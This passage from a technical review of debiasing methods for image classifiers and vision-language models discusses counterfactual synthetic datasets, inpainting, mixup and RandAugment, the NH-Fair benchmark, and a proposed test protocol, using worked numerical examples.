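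In a sample of race-and-gender sets, the share of images that matched their captions rose from 90.8% before the third filter to 97.5% after it. The final dataset has 170,832 image-text pairs, about 3% of what the researchers generated. Because CLIP did much of the filtering, the dataset may underrepresent people whose race or gender CLIP has trouble recognizing.

To test debiasing, Howard and colleagues fine-tuned three VLMs (CLIP, ALIP and FLAVA) on 80% of the occupations and evaluated them on the remaining 20%. The test queries named only the occupation. The table gives the average MaxSkew for lists as long as the number of attribute combinations, so a perfectly balanced list contains one image for each combination.

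| Attributes | CLIP before | CLIP after | ALIP before | ALIP after | FLAVA before | FLAVA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 1.02 | 0.77 | 1.40 | 1.16 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Physical characteristics and gender | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Physical characteristics and race | 1.19 | 0.87 | 1.55 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 0.97 |

The tests used occupations that were not in the fine-tuning data, and every score fell. CLIP's score fell from 1.02 to 0.77, which means that the most overrepresented combination of race and gender typically took about 2.2 of the 12 places, down from 2.8.

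CLIP's average MaxSkew before fine-tuning is no worse than chance. Twelve images drawn at random from 12 equally common groups would also average about 1.0, because short random lists are rarely balanced. Individual lists can still be badly skewed. For example, CLIP's 12 results for "doctor" included slightly more women than men but no Black women. The fine-tuned model's below-chance score suggests that it ranks the near-identical images in a set close together, so the list tends to contain whole sets. The training was meant to achieve this, but real photographs don't come in matched sets.

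The effect was smaller in absolute terms on real photographs. The version of CLIP fine-tuned for race and gender reduced MaxSkew by 19% (from 0.269 to 0.219) on VisoGender, a set of 690 pictures of people at work, and by 12% (from 0.323 to 0.283) on PATA, which has 4,934 pictures of people in various scenes. The same model's zero-shot accuracy fell from 59.3% to 55.4% on ImageNet and from 88.8% to 86.7% on CIFAR-10, while its retrieval on Flickr30k got slightly better for captions and slightly worse for images.

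The main comparisons are only with the original models. Fine-tuning on the same number of generated images without matched scenes might have worked as well, so the results are stronger evidence for the dataset as a whole than for the elaborate matching procedure.

### CMSC and counter-stereotype training

SocialCounterfactuals covers only occupations. Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs*, built a dataset called CMSC around 18 other concepts, including "compassionate", "belligerent", "weapon user", "family" and "good student". They used it to fine-tune generative VLMs.

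For each concept, the researchers wrote a detailed prompt with blanks for gender (two options), race (seven) and age (two). Stable Diffusion XL, a larger version of the same generator, first produced images for each combination of gender and age. Prompt-to-Prompt then varied the race. CLIP removed images that didn't fit the prompt, three people voted on quality and safety, and the researchers discarded surplus images to keep the groups balanced. Filtering removed about 80% of the images, leaving 48,134 for training and 12,019 for testing.

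The matching is therefore close only across race. The supplement to *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs* states that the images for a concept are otherwise identical, but its prompts differ by age for the three school-related concepts. For example, the young person with a university education sits on a campus lawn with a laptop, while the old one wears worn-out clothes and has calloused hands. Several prompts also place objects "around him" even when the person is female, the same kind of mismatch that careless caption editing produces.

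During training, the model sees an image and a question, and the correct answer names only the concept. This is the group-neutral option, since a belligerent old man and a belligerent young woman have the same answer. Plain fine-tuning treats all images alike. Counter-stereotype training gives more weight to images that contradict the model's current bias, which it measures for each attribute a and concept c:

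skew(a, c) = ln(share of a among images the model labels c / share of a among images that are c)

Suppose half the nurses in a dataset are men, but 80% of the people a model calls nurses are women. Skew is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for women and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for men. The method then changes the training data and the loss:

| | Female nurses | Male nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of each image, on average | 0.68 | 1.5 |
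| Weight in the loss, e^(−skew) | 0.63 | 2.5 |
| Combined weight | 0.43 | 3.75 |

An image with positive skew stays in the training set with probability 1/(1 + skew). Images with negative skew all stay, and the method adds an extra copy each time their accumulated skew passes 1. In this example, an image of a male nurse counts almost nine times as much as one of a female nurse. When an image has several attributes, the method uses whichever has the largest skew.

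Cheng and colleagues compared this with the original models, plain fine-tuning on the same images, and a training-free method adapted from work on hallucinations. The next table shows results on FairFace, a set of real face photographs. MaxSkew is the skew of the most favored attribute and MinSkew is the skew of the least favored, both averaged over concepts. An unbiased model would score 0 on both.

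| Model | MaxSkew: original | Plain fine-tuning | Counter-stereotype | MinSkew: original | Plain fine-tuning | Counter-stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.40 | −2.88 | −1.02 | −0.86 |
| LLaVA-13B | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.38 | −3.36 | −1.31 | −0.71 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.26 | −1.63 | −1.39 | −0.77 |
| Bunny-8B | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.26 | −1.14 | −1.00 | −0.90 |

Counter-stereotype training did best for all four models. For the two LLaVA models, most of the improvement came from plain fine-tuning on balanced images. For Qwen-VL, most of it came from the weighting, which in principle needs no generated images. The experiments didn't test the same weighting on real photographs, so we can't tell from them how much the generated images contributed.

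Scores on three general benchmarks fell by about half a point at most, but only because the researchers kept the learning rate very low. At a rate 50 times higher, Bunny's MinSkew improved from −1.07 to −0.86, but its accuracy at answering questions about text in images dropped from 65% to 41%.

The concepts in the training data also mattered. Plain fine-tuning on SocialCounterfactuals improved LLaVA-7B's MinSkew on FairFace only to −1.78, compared with −1.02 for CMSC. On the occupations in SocialCounterfactuals, fine-tuning on that dataset did better, at −0.27 compared with −0.47 for CMSC. Each dataset helped somewhat with concepts it didn't contain, though plain fine-tuning on SocialCounterfactuals worsened Qwen-VL's MinSkew on FairFace from −1.63 to −1.82.

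The test prompt began "Based on the race, gender, and age of the face" and asked the model to choose a concept, which a careful person would refuse to do. The results show that fine-tuned models stereotype less when asked to stereotype, but they don't measure how the models describe people in ordinary use.

### Replacing the people in real photographs

Both of these datasets consist entirely of generated scenes. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, kept real scenes and replaced only the people, to address a weakness of resampling. Even if a developer balances men and women in pictures with dogs, pizzas and couches separately, a model may still learn that the three together indicate a man. Colors and a person's distance from an object can also indicate gender, and these are not labeled.

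If every scene appears once with a man and once with a woman, nothing in the scene, labeled or not, can predict gender. To approximate this, the researchers masked the person in each COCO photograph and used a diffusion model to fill the gap, a technique called inpainting. The prompt was the photograph's caption, with the gender word changed where necessary so that the text matched the new image. Inpainting replaces the whole person, so it also avoids altering the appearance of someone who never agreed to it.

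The diffusion model has its own stereotypes, such as dressing women in brighter colors. Hirota and colleagues therefore generated 30 candidates for each gender and ranked them by three criteria: how well CLIP matched the image with its prompt, whether an object detector found the same objects as in the original, and how closely the colors matched the original's after shrinking both images to 14 × 14 pixels. They kept the candidate with the best combined rank. Human raters judged the objects held by or near the person to be similar to the original in 57% of the selected images, compared with 9% of images chosen at random. In the remaining 43% of selected images, the objects still changed, and some of those changes could follow gender stereotypes.

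The researchers tested two versions of the dataset. One contains only inpainted images, with a man and a woman for every scene. The other keeps the real photographs and adds an inpainted version of each with a person of the opposite gender. They trained object classifiers, including ResNet-50, and captioning models, including the generative VLM BLIP-2, and tested them on real photographs.

| Training data | ResNet-50: average precision | Gender ratio | Leakage | BLIP-2: caption quality | Gender ratio | Leakage |
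|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 | 29.5 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Oversampled | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Real and inpainted | 66.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 29.4 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Inpainted only | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 | 29.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

To get the gender ratio, the researchers hid the people in the test images and counted how often the model guessed one gender for each guess of the other. A ratio of 1 means that the scene doesn't sway it. Leakage measures how much more a model's predictions reveal about gender than the true labels or captions do. (The paper's text gives BLIP-2's leakage as 1.2, but its table has 2.5.)

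Inpainted images alone nearly removed the scene's influence on guesses of gender, with almost no loss of quality, but other methods did better on some measures. Adversarial training cut ResNet-50's leakage to 3.3, although average precision fell to 63.3. An earlier method, LIBRA, left BLIP-2 with lower leakage than the inpainted images did, at 1.9, but a gender ratio of 6.3.

### The shortcut between real and generated images

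Adding real photographs to the inpainted ones made the bias worse because generated images contain small artifacts that a model can learn to use.

Suppose a dataset has 70 photographs of men and 30 of women, close to the proportions in the COCO test set. Adding the opposite gender for each scene gives 70 generated women and 30 generated men:

| | Men | Women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 70 | 30 | 30% |
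| Generated | 30 | 70 | 70% |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The dataset is now balanced by gender, both overall and within each scene, but images with artifacts are more than twice as likely to show a woman as images without them. A model that learns this correlation will do well in training but go back to predicting "man" on real photographs.

Hirota and colleagues checked this by inpainting a random body part, such as a hand, in each test photograph. The true ratio of men to women stayed at 2.3. A ResNet-50 trained on the mixed dataset predicted 3.7 men for every woman on the original photographs, but 1.5 on the inpainted ones. For Swin-T, another classifier, the ratio fell from 3.2 to 0.6, so altering a small part of each image made it classify most people as women. BLIP-2's ratio changed less, from 2.3 to 1.8. The predictions of models trained only on inpainted images hardly changed.

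The most obvious fix for the example dataset of 1,000 photographs would have the same problem. If a developer adds 240 generated images of female doctors, three quarters of the female doctors are artificial, while all the male ones are real. A VLM could associate the image-generation artifacts with the word "doctor" and learn little about real women in white coats.

One remedy is to spread the artifacts evenly. Latent editing does this by adding both members of every pair, so whether an image is artificial is unrelated to gender. Another is to train on real and synthetic images at different stages, as Basu and colleagues did. Two recent studies of medical image classifiers support this. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) found that pretraining on balanced synthetic images and then fine-tuning on a small real set improved fairness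 much more than rebalancing the real set, and attributes the gain to this order of training. Pretraining on synthetic images with the original imbalance did worse at every size of real dataset. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) also reports gains from synthetic pretraining followed by real fine-tuning, but no consistent advantage from mixing the two. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reverse the order, starting with a biased model trained on real photographs and fine-tuning it on generated ones.

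Neither remedy makes the generated people as varied as real ones. *SynthFaces* (2026), a captioned dataset of artificial people balanced by age, race and gender, warns that people with combinations of these traits that were rare in its generators' training data may look less realistic or more alike. Equal group counts can hide this problem, as they can with GANs.

How best to mix real and generated images is still an open question for VLMs. The SynthFairCLIP research project trains CLIP models on a combination of web data and diffusion images, balancing demographic groups across professions, activities and contexts. It has released models, data and evaluation tools, but its project page gives no results. If the generated images mostly supply missing examples of particular groups, the models could learn the same shortcut as the classifiers trained on COCO. Inpainting a hand or a patch of background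 in the test images would be a simple way to check.

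## Testing augmentation against a well-tuned baseline

A debiasing method can look good only because it was compared with a poorly trained model. If a developer tunes mixup but leaves the ERM baseline at its default settings, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the tuning. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) introduces NH-Fair, a benchmark that tunes every method, including the baseline, separately on each dataset. It trains image classifiers with mixup and also tests existing VLMs without it.

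### Seven datasets, each tuned separately

| Dataset | Images | Target label | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 200,000 | Wavy hair | Men and women |
| UTKFace | 23,000 | Gender | White and non-white people |
| FairFace | 100,000 | Race, in seven categories | Men and women |
| Facet | 30,000 | Whether the face is visible | Men and women |
| HAM10000 | 10,000 | Malignant skin lesion | Younger and older patients |
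| Fitz17k | 17,000 | Malignant skin condition | Lighter and darker skin |
| Waterbirds | 11,000 | Water bird or land bird | Water and land backgrounds |

Tan and colleagues further trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. They compared the ERM baseline with 13 methods. For each combination of method and dataset, they allowed 100 to 200 trials of different learning rates, optimizers (the algorithms that update a model's weights) and other settings, then averaged five runs. The whole benchmark took over 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

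NH-Fair's version of mixup blends images from different groups. RandAugment, another method it tests, ignores groups and distorts each training image with randomly chosen operations, such as rotating or shifting it. NH-Fair leaves out RandAugment's color changes, which could have altered people's apparent skin type. It doesn't test GAN augmentation or the fair mixup penalty.

### The no-harm rule

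NH-Fair's criterion for success is fairness without harm, meaning that no group may do worse than it does under the tuned ERM baseline. The baseline therefore has to be good for both groups. To choose it, Tan and colleagues find the best accuracy any ERM model reached for each group, then pick the model that comes closest to both.

Suppose three ERM models have accuracies of 90% and 80%, 88% and 85%, and 84% and 86% for men and women. The best figures are 90% for men and 86% for women. The second model is about 2.2 points away from that ideal (√(2² + 1²)), and the others are 6 points away, so the second becomes the baseline. A debiased model then falls into one of four zones:

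| Zone | Men (baseline 88%) | Women (baseline 85%) | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 89% | 86% | Both groups gained |
| Sub-optimal | 86% | 86% | Women gained and men lost |
| Degradation | 87% | 84% | Both groups lost |
| Unwanted | 90% | 83% | Men gained and women lost |

Only the first zone satisfies the no-harm rule. For each method, the researchers choose the version with the smallest accuracy gap in that zone. If no version falls in that zone, they look in the second zone and then the third. They use validation data to choose the version and report results on separate test data.

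The rule can miss a drop in accuracy for part of a group because it divides people by group alone, not by group and label. The doctor classifier in the invented example is 89% accurate for women but correctly identifies only 60% of female doctors. A method could lower that 60% and still pass if it classified women who aren't doctors accurately enough to make up for the loss.

### Mixup helped on three datasets and RandAugment on seven

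The table gives accuracy in percent on test images, or AUC times 100 for the two medical datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k.

| Dataset | Overall: ERM | Mixup | RandAugment | Worse-served group: ERM | Mixup | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.57 | 85.61 | 86.72 | 83.76 | 82.74 | 83.89 |
| UTKFace | 92.75 | 92.62 | 93.19 | 91.78 | 91.55 | 92.19 |
| FairFace | 66.76 | 65.40 | 68.37 | 66.34 | 64.50 | 67.69 |
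| Facet | 67.55 | 67.86 | 67.83 | 64.25 | 64.54 | 64.94 |
| HAM10000 | 88.35 | 86.51 | 89.09 | 84.68 | 82.31 | 84.67 |
| Fitz17k | 89.74 | 90.62 | 91.29 | 88.39 | 89.38 | 90.15 |
| Waterbirds | 85.63 | 87.67 | 86.09 | 84.20 | 85.99 | 84.52 |

Mixup improved results for both groups on Facet, Fitz17k and Waterbirds, worsened them on CelebA, FairFace and HAM10000, and hardly changed them on UTKFace. RandAugment passed the no-harm test on all seven datasets, although on HAM10000 it only matched the baseline for the worse-served group.

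Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For the worse-served group, mixup clearly hurt performance on CelebA and FairFace. Its gain on Waterbirds was borderline, and its gains on Facet and Fitz17k could easily be chance. RandAugment clearly helped only on FairFace and Fitz17k, but it never did noticeable harm.

The Facet result means little because about 67% of the dataset's images have no visible face. A classifier that always answered "no" would score about as well as any of the three methods.

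Even this baseline could have been stronger. The main comparison used only SGD and Adam as optimizers. Tan and colleagues later trained ERM models with two others, and the result for the worse-served group reached 87.10% on Waterbirds with Adagrad and 90.45 on Fitz17k with AdamW, both higher than with mixup. Mixup might also have done better with those optimizers, but a developer could have gained more than mixup added on these datasets by changing only the baseline's optimizer.

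Tuning on validation data doesn't guarantee the same result on test data. Mixup satisfied the no-harm rule on four datasets in validation and three in testing. Resampling was in the same zone in validation and testing on only three of the seven datasets.

Basu and colleagues tuned much less, using one learning rate, weight decay and batch size throughout their tests of diffusion-generated images because their validation sets weren't balanced by group. This avoids tuning on a handful of rare examples, but a single setting may suit some methods better than others.

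### Why one metric improves while another gets worse

On CelebA, mixup lowered accuracy for both groups and slightly widened the accuracy gap between them, from 6.76 to 6.90 points. Yet its equalized odds score rose from 81.91 to 87.08, and its demographic parity score from 67.20 to 70.83. NH-Fair calculates each of these scores by subtracting the corresponding gap from 100, so higher is better. For equalized odds, it first averages the gap over the possible labels.

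The doctor classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose a debiasing method changes its results as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctors labeled "doctor" | 90% | 70% |
| Female doctors labeled "doctor" | 60% | 55% |
| Other men labeled "doctor" | 20% | 15% |
| Other women labeled "doctor" | 5% | 10% |
| Accuracy for men | 86% | 76% |
| Accuracy for women | 89% | 84% |
| Equalized odds score | 77.5 | 90 |
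| Demographic parity score | 55 | 72 |

The classifier now finds fewer doctors of either gender. Its equalized odds score improves because recall falls more for male doctors than for female doctors. The accuracy gap more than doubles because 57% of the men are doctors, so missing doctors lowers accuracy more for men than for women.

Zietlow and colleagues point out that a random or constant classifier satisfies equalized odds perfectly. In the example, a classifier that never answered "doctor" would score 100 on both fairness measures, but its accuracy would be 43% for men and 82% for women. They recommend judging a method by the accuracy of the worst-performing group. They advise against using that group's true positive rate alone, because a classifier can raise it by labeling everyone positive.

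For a developer who wants equalized odds on CelebA, gap regularization, the simple penalty that fair mixup was designed to improve on, was a better option than mixup. It had almost the same overall accuracy as mixup (85.62%) and an equalized odds score of 93.94. It also had a smaller accuracy gap and higher accuracy for the worse-served group (83.17%), though the baseline did better still for that group.

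RandAugment did the opposite, widening the accuracy gap on five of the seven datasets, usually because the better-served group gained more. The no-harm rule allows this. Tan and colleagues' claim that augmentation "consistently delivers parity gains" is too strong, because the equalized odds score rose on four datasets, stayed the same on one and fell slightly on two.

Fairness measures can also make inaccurate VLMs look fair. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) asked generative VLMs whether two face photographs showed the same person. On one benchmark, the error rate was 5.1% for FaceLLM-8B and 33.7% for Qwen2-VL-2B. Qwen2-VL-2B had lower relative inequality in false matches between ethnic groups (a Gini coefficient of 0.059, against 0.092 for FaceLLM-8B) because it made many errors for every group. But FaceLLM-8B was the fairest model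 tested by the absolute difference between groups.

### Waterbirds makes debiasing look easier

Much of the evidence for mixup comes from Waterbirds, where the "groups" are backgrounds. Tan and colleagues warn against relying on it to evaluate fairness. The equalized odds scores show why:

| Dataset | ERM | Mixup | Change with mixup | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 81.91 | 87.08 | +5.17 | 81.80 |
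| UTKFace | 97.62 | 97.61 | −0.01 | 97.49 |
| FairFace | 96.22 | 96.55 | +0.33 | 96.83 |
| Facet | 96.47 | 97.50 | +1.03 | 94.37 |
| HAM10000 | 88.17 | 91.14 | +2.97 | 91.84 |
| Fitz17k | 94.92 | 96.20 | +1.28 | 95.27 |
| Waterbirds | 66.53 | 81.42 | +14.89 | 90.87 |

Mixup's gain on Waterbirds is almost three times its largest gain on any demographic dataset. Several other methods also improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds, which Tan and colleagues found harder to do on demographic datasets. They suggest that a correlation between a bird and its background may be easier to remove than the subtler, more persistent differences between demographic groups.

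The test sets may explain part of the contrast too. Waterbirds has equal numbers of water and land backgrounds in its test set, so a classifier scores better if it ignores the background. The researchers split most of the demographic datasets at random, so demographic group can still help a classifier predict the label.

Resampling did much better than mixup on Waterbirds by this measure, which fits the earlier evidence that resampling accounts for the gains from selective mixup on that dataset. On CelebA, only mixup helped, which suggests that blending had some effect of its own, but the two methods may have weighted the combinations of gender and hair type differently.

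### Zero-shot results for VLMs

NH-Fair's VLM results show how existing models compare with a tuned classifier. Tan and colleagues did not train any of these VLMs with mixup, so the results say nothing about whether mixup would help them. They matched images to captions with CLIP and BLIP-2 and asked the generative models short questions, such as whether the person in a photograph had wavy hair. All of these models now have newer successors. On CelebA, the results were:

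| Model | Accuracy | Worse-served group | Accuracy gap | Equalized odds score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM baseline (ResNet-18) | 86.6 | 83.8 | 6.8 | 81.9 |
| CLIP | 74.1 | 67.4 | 16.0 | 83.7 |
| BLIP-2 | 47.4 | 36.8 | 18.1 | 97.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 44.8 | 32.7 | 20.8 | 97.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 68.8 | 66.0 | 4.7 | 92.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.0 | 72.2 | 4.5 | 92.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.7 | 80.5 | 7.6 | 84.8 |

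None of the VLMs matched the small classifier's accuracy for either gender. LLaVA had the highest equalized odds score in the table, but it was less accurate than random guessing. The comparison favors the classifier because it was trained on CelebA's own labels for wavy hair. On UTKFace, where the task was to identify gender, every VLM beat the baseline. The benchmark also includes FairerCLIP and SFID, two methods that adjust CLIP's vectors to reduce bias. On CelebA, they narrowed CLIP's accuracy gap only from 16.0 points to 15.6 and 13.7, respectively.

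Larger models were usually more accurate but didn't reliably have smaller accuracy gaps. Averaged over the five non-medical datasets, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 68.2% at 7 billion parameters to 70.8% at 34 billion, while its gap grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points. Gemma 3's gap fell from 10.5 points at 4 billion parameters to 2.1 at 12 billion, then rose to 3.2 at 27 billion. Llama 3.2's gap was 10.1 points at 11 billion parameters and 11.1 at 90 billion. Switching model families generally made more difference than choosing a larger model.

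The wording of the question can matter even more. Gemma 3 12B had a gap of 1.8 points when asked whether the person was "wavy-haired", and 23.6 points when asked to "classify hair texture as wavy or non-wavy". Tan and colleagues describe the results as broadly consistent across prompts, with a few extreme cases, but a change this large could hide the effect of any debiasing method or be mistaken for it.

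Models may also refuse to answer. When asked for open-ended descriptions of people's ethnic background in FairFace, Llama 3.2 90B refused 95% of the time. If a debiased model refuses more often than the original, comparing only the answers they give could be misleading.

### Ordinary augmentation as a control for GAN images

NH-Fair can't say whether GAN images beat RandAugment, but an experiment by Zietlow and colleagues on CelebA classifiers addresses the question. They measured accuracy for the worse-served gender with and without images from adaptive g-SMOTE, their method for generating images between the latent vectors of similar photographs:

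| Ordinary augmentation | Without GAN images | With GAN images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.15% | 89.63% | 0.48 |
| Random crops | 89.56% | 89.85% | 0.29 |
| Random rotations | 89.66% | 89.75% | 0.09 |
| Random flips | 89.78% | 89.86% | 0.08 |
| RandAugment | 90.17% | 90.33% | 0.16 |

RandAugment alone raised accuracy by about a point, twice as much as the GAN images alone. The GAN images helped in every row of the table, but their benefit was two thirds smaller when the classifier already used RandAugment. Testing them only against unaugmented training would have made them look much better. The table has no error bars, so the smallest gains may not be real.

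In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024), however, RandAugment raised a vision transformer's average accuracy by about 0.5% but lowered accuracy on a minority of classes by about 4%. Ordinary augmentation therefore needs the same group-by-group checks as mixup or GAN-generated data.

### Swapping parts of faces

A smaller study shows what happens when a test lacks some of these checks. In *Debiasing Computer Vision Models using Data Augmentation based Adversarial Techniques*, Kumar, Mandal and colleagues (2024) edited only the faces in their training photographs. Their first method, Partial Mix, divides a male face and a female face into four squares each, combines randomly chosen squares from both, and pastes the result back into the photograph. The second adds random noise to the face. Despite the title, neither method trains a second network as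 an adversary.

The researchers collected images for ten classes from Google. Men outnumbered women four to one in five of them, including "CEO" and "engineer", and women outnumbered men four to one in the other five, including "nurse" and "school teacher". They fine-tuned four convolutional networks and four vision transformers, with five models of each type, and tested them on a gender-balanced set. The table averages the published accuracies for each family:

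| Training data | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 69.8% | 50.0% |
| Skewed, with Partial Mix | 70.0% | 48.3% |
| Skewed, with noise | 71.0% | 49.3% |
| Manually balanced | 77.3% | 53.5% |

No convolutional network gained more than 2 points from either method, and no transformer gained anything. Manually balanced photographs beat both methods for all eight architectures. Noise did at least as well as Partial Mix on every convolutional network, so the small gains may have come from hiding faces rather than combining genders. Kumar and colleagues suggest that transformers rely more on other cues, such as clothing and objects, which neither method changes.

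The paper presents these results as a reduction in gender bias, but it reports only overall accuracy. A classifier could gain a point by recognizing more male engineers but no more female ones. The paper also reports that both methods made the datasets more diverse, as measured by a score for how much the images' features differ. Adding noise to faces raises that score without adding new people.

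### A test protocol

A fair test of mixup or GAN augmentation needs at least six kinds of training run:

| Training images | Without RandAugment | With RandAugment |
|---|---|---|
| Original | ERM baseline | Ordinary augmentation only |
| Resampled | Resampling only | Resampling and ordinary augmentation |
| Mixup blends or GAN images | The method alone | The method and ordinary augmentation |

The resampled set should give each combination of group and label the same weight it has in the set with blends or GAN images. The most important comparison is in the last column, between the method and resampling when both use RandAugment, because it shows what the method adds to two alternatives that take little compute. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) includes part of this design, comparing its GAN with balanced sampling and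 a version of mixup.

1. **Set aside real images for testing.** Do this before training the GAN or making any blends, so that no test image influences them. Generated test images can be a useful supplement. *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2025) found similar differences between groups on real and synthetic images for three melanoma classifiers. But only real images can show whether a model has come to depend on the artifacts in generated ones.

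2. **Give every run the same tuning budget.** The search should cover the optimizer and learning rate, as well as the number of added images. According to *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026), the amount that best reduces a gap need not balance the groups exactly. The amount of real data matters too. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* reports that 40,000 synthetic images improved results for the worst subgroup when there were at least 40,000 real ones, but did harm when there were only 500.

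3. **Repeat each run with at least five random seeds.** If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, a difference of less than about 1.5 points between two five-run averages could easily be chance. More seeds reduce this uncertainty but can't make up for a test set with too few people from a group.

4. **Report results for each group and label.** Readers need the true and false positive rates for every group, alongside accuracy and any summary score. They can then see whether a gap closed because one group gained or because another lost. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* also recommends reporting how much a bias score changes when someone alters features unrelated to gender, such as the background.

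5. **For VLMs, vary the prompt and count refusals.** The original and the debiased model should answer the same questions in several wordings. Accuracy on these questions doesn't measure stereotyped associations, which need separate tests.

6. **Test on a second dataset from another source.** *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) trained image generators on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, and used their output to balance a diagnosis between the sexes. It then tested the classifiers on MIMIC, a different collection, where augmentation still improved performance. For a classifier of people's occupations, the second dataset should contain real photographs of people, since success on Waterbirds is a poor guide to success on demographic groups.

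## Stereotypes that remain after the data are balanced

Adding 240 images of female doctors and 120 of men in other occupations makes gender and occupation statistically independent in the example dataset. A model trained on the balanced data can still link doctors to men, even if the added images have no GAN faults such as inherited skew or telltale artifacts. The photographs may differ by gender in ways that nobody labeled. A pretrained model may already have learned the link, and new images may do little to weaken a link in its text encoder. Balancing gender also doesn't balance race or age.

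### Unlabeled cues

Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested balanced data on image classifiers in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018). They trained ResNet-50 to name the objects in COCO photographs or the activities in imSitu, a set of photographs labeled with verbs such as "cooking". They trained a second network to guess the person's gender from the classifier's predictions alone, and another to guess it from the true labels. Random guessing would be right half the time.

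To measure amplification, the researchers added random errors to the true labels until the labels were only as accurate as the predictions, then took the difference between the two success rates. To balance the data, they deleted photographs until each label occurred about equally often with men and women.

| Training data | Photographs | Gender guessed from labels | Gender guessed from predictions | Amplification (points) |
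|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

Balancing the data made gender hard to guess from the labels but didn't reduce amplification. Gender became harder to guess from the classifier's predictions on COCO, but stayed almost as easy to guess on imSitu. Part of the amplification may come from the method, because the network used to guess gender was given the classifier's detailed scores but only yes-or-no labels. That can't explain why gender was still almost as easy to guess from the imSitu predictions after balancing.

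Wang and colleagues suggest that the classifiers used features that nobody had labeled, such as children in photographs of people cooking. Some invented numbers show how this could work:

| | Photographs | With a child |
|---|---|---|
| Women cooking | 100 | 60 |
| Men cooking | 100 | 20 |
| Women doing something else | 100 | 30 |
| Men doing something else | 100 | 10 |

Cooking is exactly balanced by gender here, but two thirds of the photographs with a child show cooking, so a classifier can gain accuracy by using children as a sign of cooking. If it predicted "cooking" for every photograph with a child, it would apply the label to 45% of the women and 15% of the men.

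Children are one of many such cues. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, hid different parts of COCO photographs and trained classifiers to predict perceived gender from what was left. They used ResNet-50 for most tests and simpler models for those based on object lists or average color. An AUC of 50% would mean the remaining information was useless for predicting perceived gender.

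| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 93.4% |
| Person on a black background | 92.7% |
| Background, with the person's shape blacked out | 79.6% |
| List of labeled objects | 75.4% |
| White silhouette on a black background | 74.8% |
| Background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| Positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| Size and position of the rectangle | 58.0% |
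| Average red, green and blue values | 58.0% |

Color probably helps classifiers predict gender because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear in close-up. Women filled 18% of the image on average and men 13%. Meister and colleagues found similar results after balancing the number of men and women. Some cues also carried over to a different dataset. A classifier trained on COCO backgrounds reached 60.7% on OpenImages with a rectangle covering the person.

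A developer can't balance every cue one by one. Even ten object types chosen at random from COCO's 80 predicted gender with an AUC of 58.0%. Putting a man and a woman into every scene, as in the inpainting experiments on COCO, avoids the need to list background cues. But it doesn't automatically equalize pose or clothing, which the image generator determines.

Meister and colleagues note that a model trained for another task won't necessarily use these cues, and that some differences between images of men and women may be harmless. A developer still has to test whether changing a cue changes the model's answer.

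### Associations learned in pretraining

Most tests of augmentation on VLMs fine-tune a model already trained on a huge number of unbalanced image-caption pairs. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained over 150 CLIP models from scratch, balancing the data for different parts of the training to see how much the timing matters.

They distinguish two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a general preference for one group, such as scoring "man" above "woman" for a photograph that shows no person. Association bias links a group to a label, such as an occupation.

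Their balancing algorithm, M4, gives each image-caption pair a weight q between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping it. For a group with target share π, the weights should satisfy two conditions as closely as possible:

average of q(s − π) = 0

average of q(s − π)y = 0, for every label y

Here s is 1 if the pair belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, and y is 1 if it has the label. The first condition gives the group its target share of the whole dataset, and the second gives it the same share of the pairs with each label. With a target of one half, the example dataset would meet both conditions if M4 kept a quarter of the male doctors, two thirds of the women in other occupations, and everyone else.

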